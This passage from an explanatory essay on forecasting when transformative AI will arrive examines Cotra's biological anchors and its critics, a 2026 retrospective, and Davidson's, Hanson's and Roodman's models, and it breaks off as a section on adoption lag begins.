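Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the cost of training instead. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she asked when a developer could afford to train a model that would bring about transformative AI (TAI). She meant a model whose copies, working together, would raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This milestone differs from HLMI because a model that automated scientific research might meet it without being able to do every job.

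She first asked how much compute it would take to train the model with 2020 algorithms. She started from an estimate that the brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's figure.

Cotra based her lowest estimate on a human lifetime. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold because AI learns much less efficiently than children do. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She also reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model, so she ruled out anything below that level and gave less probability to values up to 10^27. This moved the median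 to 10^28.

The highest estimate comes from evolution. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years, or about 10^16 seconds, ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor since then had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, doing 10,000 FLOP a second. With 10^21 of them alive at any time, the total is 10^41 FLOP. She thought developers could search more efficiently than evolution did, but she did not lower the estimate, partly to make up for computation she hadn't counted.

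Three more anchors combine the brain's speed with the way neural networks learn. Their formula is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8.

*F* is the computation the model does while processing as much data as a person takes in during one second. Cotra set it at 10^16, ten times the brain's rate, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain. *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network), which she set at 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. *K* × *P*^0.8 is the number of training examples. *K* is about 1,700, and the exponent comes from the behaviour of existing networks.

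*H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is not the same as METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks a finished model can do. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might need years of experience for each lesson. With *H* at one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, the formula gives

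10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

Cotra used a range of values for each input, so her medians differ somewhat from this shortcut.

Horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as quickly as people do, and standard training methods are far less efficient than that. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professionals practise for a few years. Developers might therefore have to train a model to be good at learning. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, which suggests a horizon of months or years.

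But some training methods can also shorten the effective horizon. A model can copy human experts, learn from people's immediate ratings, or build a long decision out of short steps of reasoning. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to long ones. Cotra tried a simple calculation in which each timescale, starting with the shortest, takes a fixed share of the remaining training data. A share of 80% gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, and a share of 20% gives 4.4 years.

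The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA, on the reasoning that evolution selected among compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. She calculated that if they could, training a model to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost only a couple of million dollars in 2020, yet nobody had done it. The ordinary neural network formula put the cost at about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had.

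| Anchor | Effective horizon | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Not used | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Not used | 10^41 | 10% |
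| More than any anchor predicts | | | 10% |

These figures come from the report itself. Some summaries give different ones, including Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, which weights the short horizon at 15% and the long horizon at 20%.

The weights are judgements, and Cotra presented them that way. Half of the probability lies below roughly 10^35 FLOP, about a trillion times the roughly 10^23 FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

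David Roodman's main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of this mixing of anchors. A weighted mixture treats the anchors as rival theories, one of which is right, but a forecaster could instead treat each as a noisy measurement of the same quantity. If two equally reliable anchors give estimates of 10^30 and 10^36, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, mixing them gives a standard deviation of 4.2 orders of magnitude, while combining them as independent measurements gives 2.1. The wider estimate seems safer for Cotra's anchors because they share an estimate of the brain's speed and contradict each other about how learning works.

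### From a requirement to a year

Cotra then forecast spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. For comparison, the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of US GDP and the Apollo programme at 0.8%. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computation needed every two to three and a half years. She set limits on both improvements, and the limit for algorithms depended on the anchor.

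The medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By 2045, prices have halved eight times, so each dollar buys 256 times as much, and spending has reached its limit, about $440 billion if US GDP grows by 3% a year. A developer can then afford 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP. Algorithms have also improved by the thousandfold maximum that Cotra allowed for this anchor, which cuts the training requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Training therefore becomes affordable in the mid-2040s.

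Across all the anchors, Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that developers could afford the computation for transformative AI by 2030, rising to 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These figures don't allow for regulation or other delays, so Cotra thought the model was too optimistic about the near future. She thought it was too pessimistic about later decades, because researchers would probably find other routes to transformative AI. Her overall median estimate was 2050.

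### Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the value of a bound

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains, evolution and AI use computation in different ways, so the total for one can't be used to estimate what another needs. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies two numbers with far fewer operations than a person's neurons perform to do the same. Conversely, a developer with as much computation as evolution used might have no idea how to produce intelligence with it. Yudkowsky expected that, well before 2050, somebody would discover a new method that made Cotra's calculation irrelevant.

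In one of Cotra's own examples, AlphaStar's training used less computation than evolution used in an average second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar would be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. It is clearly more capable, which suggests that evolution's total is more than enough. But because the comparison can be wrong by so many orders of magnitude, forecasters can't use it to estimate how much less would be enough.

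Yudkowsky also complained that such estimates always put AGI about 30 years away. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of the dispute, paraphrases him as saying that somebody will publish another such estimate two years before the end of the world. The record partly supports him. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists a 1988 prediction by Moravec of AGI in 2010, 22 years ahead, which he changed in 1999 to 2040, 41 years ahead. His 1988 book also predicted, however, that personal computers would not match the brain's power until about 2028. In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Cotra's estimate of 2050 was exactly 30 years away when she made it.

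However, not all of these dates keep moving later. The date Kurzweil and Legg predicted looks far more plausible now than it did in 2000. In 2022, two years after her original forecast, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that critics misunderstood what the anchors were for. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but still finds the method useful because it limits the range of plausible dates. If brute-force training on evolution's scale would probably work, the year it becomes affordable is a rough latest date for AI, since a better method could only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky's expectation of a new discovery is then a reason to forecast a date well before this limit, but not a reason to reject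 the limit.

This is a good defence of the method but not of a median of 2050. The limit was also very loose, since on Cotra's trends developers could not afford evolution's total until the late 2070s. It is not certain to be a limit at all. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the 10^41 FLOP covers only the animals' nervous systems. Simulating an environment detailed enough for intelligence to evolve might take far more computation than simulating the animals. Cotra thought the environment would probably take less, but was not confident of this.

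### A model that depends on its trends

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the long discussion of brains and worms hid how little of the model affected the forecast. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, it will eventually pass any requirement, however absurd, so the forecast mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, will continue. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the related complaint that Cotra devoted most of her effort to the requirement, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little to prices, algorithms and spending.

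The model does more than restate its assumptions, because it derives a date from them. But nostalgebraist was right to worry about those assumptions, and gave algorithmic progress as an example. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image-recognition software.

That study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built and might have to solve several separate problems to get there. She had few alternatives to the study, because the only other survey she knew of dated from 2013 and mostly covered other kinds of software.

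### The 2026 retrospective

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares the forecast with what has happened since. Most of the assumptions that critics had attacked held up. Progress since 2020 came largely from more computing power, it was fairly smooth, and no new method made the calculation irrelevant. Cotra was also close on chip prices and companies' willingness to spend, and so foresaw much of the data-centre boom.

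Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament predicted spending less accurately than Cotra. The median superforecaster expected the largest AI experiment to use $35 million of computation by the end of 2024. When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' predictions into Cotra's model, the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra on algorithms, predicting that the computation needed for the same performance would halve every 1.6 years.

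The serious error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. According to the retrospective, Cotra's assumptions implied that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but it actually grew by about 200%, or threefold. Progress looks slow on easy tasks because researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. Many more improvements were still possible at the frontier. Cotra's downward adjustment increased the error, but the study's own rate of 1.7-fold a year would have closed only about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

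Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues support the higher figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, and even 22 months is shorter than any halving time Cotra used.

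The retrospective puts growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, from 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and threefold progress in algorithms. It gives the rate that Cotra expected as 3.6-fold for both together. At those rates, twelve orders of magnitude take

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

Counting from 2020, the first gives 2042 and the second 2032.

The lower rate is probably still too high to match the original forecast, since it leads to 2042, well before Cotra's median. Multiplying her trends for the years after 2025 gives only 2.3- to 2.6-fold growth a year. At 2.5-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which leads to 2050.

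The higher rate is uncertain too. If better algorithms halved the compute requirement only every 22 months, effective compute would grow 5.3-fold a year and take 17 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. If physical compute instead grew fivefold a year, the rate on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold, the same increase would take only ten years.

Cotra's horizon describes how quickly feedback arrives in training, not how long a task takes people. Under her short-horizon hypothesis, a model trained mainly on rapid feedback could still learn to do long tasks. The retrospective is therefore mistaken to count METR's results, which show that AI can already do tasks that take people hours, as evidence against the short-horizon anchor. Today's models learn much of what they know by predicting the next word, so their success on these tasks is, if anything,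 evidence for a short horizon.

A better treatment of uncertainty would have improved the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised it for using single numbers for the trends while giving the computing power required a wide distribution. His adjusted forecast, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), was that transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040. He had two more years of data than Cotra, but he was right that her model assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress.

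### Davidson's model with corrected inputs

Tom Davidson extended the method in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra's trends continue at rates fixed in advance, whereas in Davidson's model AI gradually takes over the research that improves chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster as AI improves. The simulation divides this research into many tasks and automates the easier ones first. Each newly automated task frees people to work on the rest and speeds up progress towards automating the next.

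Davidson's end point is AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The feedback brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox reran the model with newer data. His post, *Takeoff speeds update*, describes two changes. He raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, and he cut the training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP because AI could probably already automate 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research. The model then gave a mean date of 2030 for full economic automation, with 2027 or 2028 in his central scenario and 2035 in his conservative one. His aggressive scenario gave 2026, which is almost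 certainly wrong because the year is nearly over. The retrospective reports that the corrected growth rates move the model's date for AGI to 2030, but Crox had also lowered the training requirement.

We can roughly separate the effects of the two changes by ignoring the feedback and starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, which is 13 orders of magnitude below 10^36. At 2.5-fold growth a year, reaching 10^36 takes 33 years, until 2053. At 12-fold growth, it takes 12 years, until 2032. Cutting the requirement to 10^32 moves the date to 2028. Faster growth therefore accounts for 21 of the 25 years, and the lower requirement for about four.

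### How much the biology contributes

The same calculation works for all of Cotra's anchors. Each date below is the year effective compute would reach the anchor's median if it grew at a constant rate from 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2039 | 2030 |
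| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

Choosing the long horizon over the short one delays the forecast by 18 years at the slow growth rate but by only seven at the fast one. Changing the growth rate from 2.5 to 10.7 moves the medium-horizon date by 18 years, so this rate, Cotra's least-researched input, mattered as much as the horizon, her biggest source of uncertainty.

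The record since 2020 therefore supports the method's use of compute trends much more than its use of biology. Cotra was right to treat effective compute as the main measure of progress, and with the right growth rate her model would have given a very early forecast. But it would have done so with almost any compute requirement between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. The biological anchors did help by making such a range seem reasonable when developers had little other evidence.

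Forecasters can now estimate the computing power needed without relying on biology. Crox based an estimate on the share of AI research that models can already automate. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines similar trends in spending, prices and algorithms with an estimate based on how language models improve with scale.

The agreement between the corrected models and current forecasts is also weak evidence. Crox and the retrospective corrected the input after it was already known to have failed. Many of today's forecasters base their dates on the same growth in computing power, so they are likely to agree with a model built on it whether or not the model is right.

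The fast rate may not last. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, with electricity as the most likely constraint. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for ten years, such a run would be worth about 10^34 FLOP in 2020 terms, close to the medium-horizon anchor. But *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

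Suppose the slowdown starts at the end of 2028, when effective compute still has 2.7 of the twelve orders of magnitude left to grow. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the remaining growth takes a little over four years instead of under three, and the date moves from late 2031 to 2033. If algorithmic progress slows as much as compute does, the date moves to 2038. The second case is plausible if a shortage of chips for experiments slows research, as critics of fast forecasts expect.

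The anchors have barely been tested so far. If effective compute has grown at the fast rate, it passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025. No transformative model had appeared by then, which is some evidence against that anchor, though Cotra already thought it unlikely to be right. If effective compute reaches 10^38 FLOP in the mid-2030s and the economy is still growing at its usual pace, the three neural network anchors will look too low as well.

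## Estimating arrival from historical timescales

Forecasters can use historical data to estimate when AGI might arrive without knowing how AI works or how much computing power it needs. Some treat each year in which researchers fail to build AGI as evidence of how hard it is. Others extrapolate from the long record of economic growth to estimate when growth will next accelerate sharply.

### Learning from years of failure

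Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the chance is the same every day and that, before the first sunrise, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His answer, now called Laplace's rule of succession, is (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2). AI research is usually dated from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

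*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains that Laplace's rule of succession gives probabilities that are too high for the early years of research. The rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of developing general AI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Its results also depend on an arbitrary unit of time, because counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

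Davidson replaced the 50% with *p*, the forecaster's own estimate of the chance of success on the first trial. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (*n* + 1/*p*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *p*, the chance of success on the first trial, is 1/2. Davidson's central value of *p* for AGI is 1/300, with each calendar year as a trial. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. After 70 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2026, the chance for the next year is 1 / (70 + 300), or 0.27%. After *n* failed trials, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m* / (*n* + 1/*p* + *m* − 1), which for the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

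| First-year chance, *p* | Next year, after 70 failures | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure lower an initial annual estimate of 1/300 only slightly, from 0.33% to 0.27%, because someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from a few decades. The lack of success since the 1950s is therefore a weak reason to expect a long wait. Anyone who now puts the annual chance very low must have thought from the start that AGI would take many hundreds of years.

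The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on *p*, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with four reference classes. He thought the most informative was ambitious technology that an established scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, a period that would end in 2031 if counted from 1956. Because this list leaves out failed projects, he conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a *p* of 1/300. The rarity of technologies that transformed work and society suggested a *p* below 1/130. Mathematicians had resolved about 1 in 170 notable conjectures a year, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He also guessed that scientists were pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that fewer than one would arrive every 20 years on average, which implies a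 *p* of at most about 1/100.

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says other people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless because no clear-cut "first trial" exists. Davidson answers that the trials are only a device for spreading probability over possible waiting times. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. When he gave these models the same chance of success over the first century as the simple model, their yearly chances after 50 years were within about a factor of two of the simple model's. However, they assume nothing about how many steps are left, which is what people disagree about.

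### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, and they have far better computers. Davidson therefore also defined a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI and as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. He used percentages because the amount of research or compute needed could be anywhere within many orders of magnitude.

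He assumed that a *p* of 1/300 describes a field whose research effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research grew by about 11% a year, judging by the number of papers. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043). The 70 years since 1956 count as 174 ordinary years and the next ten as 25, so the chance of arrival in the next ten years is 25 / (174 + 300 + 25 − 1), or 5%.

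Davidson's central assumption for compute was that five doublings of the largest training run are equivalent to one doubling of total research. An ordinary field takes 16.5 years to double its total research, so each doubling of compute counts as 3.3 ordinary years. He started from the amount of compute one dollar could buy in 1956, and his figures imply growth of nearly 18 orders of magnitude by 2020. The table extends his calculation to 2026, assuming fivefold annual growth after 2020.

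| What counts as a trial | Ordinary years, 1956–2026 | Ordinary years, next ten | Chance in next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 1% more research, growing 11% a year | 174 | 25 | 5% |
| 1% more compute, still growing fivefold a year | 239 | 76 | 12% |
| 1% more compute, slowing to 2.5-fold a year | 239 | 44 | 7.5% |

Counting effort increases both the number of past failures and the number of future chances to succeed. When *p* is small, the future chances matter more, so the forecast rises. The conversion rate between compute and research is very uncertain because Davidson based it on a single measurement of progress in image recognition. The 12% forecast would become 20% if one doubling of compute were equivalent to one doubling of research, and 8% if it took ten doublings of compute.

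In 2021, Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% based on calendar years, 8% based on researcher-years and 15% based on compute. Combining them, and allowing an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The 4.6% is now probably too low even on his method, because he assumed that the most expensive training run would cost only $1 billion by 2036. Cotra had expected training runs to reach that cost in 2025, which was roughly correct.

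### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson used two million years of estimated world product, the value of everything people produce, to look for the next acceleration in growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) describes this history as three exponential modes of growth, each over a hundred times faster than the one before.

| Mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Doublings of world product |
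|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 |

The 2020 date for industry looks odd because Hanson allowed modes to overlap. If *x* is what the old mode would produce and *y* is what the new one would, the total is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). The higher *a* is, the more sudden the change. The best-fitting *a* for farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, a transition so slow that the new mode would not outweigh the old one until 2020.

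Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the earlier speed-ups implies that the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode would begin, he assumed that each mode lasts for about as many doublings as a previous one did. By that rule, the next mode should already have begun in 1976 or 1996. Using the growth of animal brains before humans as the precedent instead gave 2072. A simpler version, which adds four exponentials together, gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

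The forecast dates span two centuries, so they are of little use for planning. Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simple version forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060. He concluded that the method is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. The growth rates now look doubtful too, because the world economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) put the doubling time at 15 years, and his preferred version implies that it should since have been falling towards 6.3 years.

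Hanson's date is also for a surge in growth, whatever its cause. One possible cause he mentions is computers that replace most human labour. In that case, the surge would come after firms had put them to work, so AI would have to reach the necessary capability earlier.

### Roodman's accelerating economy

David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted one continuous process to the same kind of data. The model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) is, apart from random shocks and a term for depreciation,

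growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is world product and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the feedback that could cause this: more people have more ideas, which raise output, which supports more people.

Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by 46% and makes the next doubling about a third shorter. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, as with time horizons whose doublings keep getting shorter. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. Other choices of data moved it to 2041 or 2060, and fitting the model to population instead of output gave 2175.

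He reads the result as a sign that growth could rise enormously, with AI the most plausible cause, or that the economy is less stable than it looks. He doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output rose sharply and then collapsed to zero. Forecasters therefore can't use the formula to tell whether an AI boom or a catastrophe is coming.

The predicted date has also moved later: with data up to 2000, Roodman's model put the explosion in 2031, so 19 more years of history delayed it by 16 years. The date moved because growth since 1960 has persistently been slower than the model predicts from the economy's size. Without shocks or depreciation, the time left is 1 / (*B* × current growth rate). Doubling in 19 years means growth of about 3.6% a year, which leaves 50 years and gives a date near 2069. Reaching infinity by 2047 would have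 required growth of about 6.5% in 2019.

Other studies find no recent acceleration. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth slows. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), finds that this yearly amount jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These jumps are a little like Hanson's modes, but three jumps at unequal intervals aren't enough to predict when a fourth would come. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who compiled most of the data Hanson used, argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that the great rupture already happened, in the long nineteenth century.

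### The population forecast for November 2026

A date forecast with a formula like Roodman's has just arrived. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a formula to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

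The formula's projections were fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to fail only around 1993. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that it had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Instead, people chose to have fewer children, a possibility von Foerster had left out. Three decades of good predictions did not guarantee that the process behind them would continue.

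Falling birth rates might also explain why economic growth stopped accelerating, since higher output no longer led to more people. A reader's review of *1960*, an essay on the end of accelerating growth, points out that AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers, because software workers can be copied. This is a good argument that AI could speed up growth, but it doesn't help estimate when AI will be able to replace workers, because it assumes that AI already can.

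### Few cases and a choice of comparisons

Hanson had three growth modes to learn from, with two transitions between them, or three transitions if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier mode. Almost any pattern will fit so few cases, and most of the figures are guesses about people who left no records. In the debate over *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), Ben Garfinkel said he would be surprised if one variable, some noise and a few fixed parameters could describe ten thousand years of economic change. He thought the most likely alternative was that growth in each earlier era was messy, with only a rough ceiling on its speed.

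In the comments on Garfinkel's paper, Roodman replied that forecasters often do better when they consider a crude historical comparison alongside their detailed knowledge. He also objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, although any value above zero leads to infinity. But he accepted that growth may have come in bursts, that the bursts may all be over, and that the data are too poor for anyone to be sure that elaborate mathematics works better than a verbal argument. His reply justifies keeping some probability on a dramatic change but does little to support 2047 in particular.

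Davidson faces the same problem in choosing a reference class. AGI resembles an ambitious engineering project, an unsolved conjecture and an industrial revolution, and each comparison gives a different *p*. Collecting more data can't settle the choice, because the disagreement is about which data are relevant. Testing the method on old predictions would help. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter and checking how well his formula would have forecast them, but had not done so.

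### Evolution and civilisation as clocks

Some people conclude that AI must be very far off because evolution took about 600 million years to get from the first neurons to human intelligence, and civilisation existed for thousands of years without building a thinking machine. Davidson considered a version of this argument in which people have been trying to automate their work since society began, so the forecast should count years of effort from 5000 BC instead of 1956. With a *p* of 1/300, this change cuts the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%.

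The calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the age of computers. Davidson corrected for this by weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress in a leading country. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance of arrival by 2036 rises to about 3%. Later starting dates have less effect. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises the chance only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

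The argument from evolution makes the same mistake on a larger scale. Unlike engineers, evolution had no goal and couldn't plan. Roodman observes that people took about a century to build machines for flight, vision, calculation and other things that evolution needed millions of years to produce. Cotra made better use of the comparison by counting the computation evolution performed, though this gives at most a rough limit. The argument also has a selection effect, because anyone asking the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Its arrival here therefore can't show how easy or hard it was to evolve.

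A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* used a selection effect to argue for an early arrival date. More people become interested in when AI will arrive as it approaches. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling period before it arrives, so anyone asking the question is probably close to its arrival. But people could have reasoned this way during any earlier boom in AI research, and they would have been wrong.

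### Updating the starting point

Davidson meant his estimate as a prior, a probability to hold before looking at direct evidence, not as a complete forecast. He asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He says such a prior has little practical use when people can measure progress towards the goal, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. In 2021 he thought that leaving out direct evidence made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Since then AI has learned to complete tasks that take people days, so leaving out direct evidence now probably makes them too low.

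A forecaster can add the missing evidence with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive within ten years than if it won't. Suppose a forecaster judges that recent progress is 20 times more probable in the first case. A prior of 2.6%, or odds of about 1 to 37, then rises to 35%, a prior of 0.9% rises to 16%, and the compute-based prior of 12% rises to nearly 75%. The figure of 20 is invented for illustration, and a real one would have to come from evidence such as time horizons and measured research speed-ups. A forecaster who starts from the compute-based prior should leave the growth of compute out of the ratio, because the prior already includes it.

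## Estimating the delay between capability and widespread use

Once forecasters have a date for a capability, they still need to estimate the adoption lag. They usually look at how quickly earlier technologies spread and then decide how closely AI resembles them.

### The S-shaped adoption curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the most reluctant users are left. The standard formula for this pattern is the logistic curve:

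*s*(*t*) = *S* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *s* is the share of users, or of work, that has switched by year *t*. *S* is the ceiling, the share that will ever switch. Adoption reaches half the ceiling in year *t*₀, and *k* determines how fast adoption rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4 / *k* years, or 29 years when *k* is 0.15.

If everyone will eventually switch, two dated observations are enough to determine the adoption curve. But early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt. Far below the ceiling, the curve is nearly exponential, so a technology that will stop at 40% looks the same at first as one that will reach 100%.

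Adoption takes time for several reasons. The new method may cost more than the old one at first. Firms have to reorganise work around it and pay for whatever it needs, such as training, software or better records. A law may reserve a task for a licensed person, and somebody has to be liable when the machine makes a mistake. Users have to trust the machine. Automating physical work also requires equipment that takes manufacturers years to build, and owners are slow to replace the equipment they already have.

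### Factory electrification and computers

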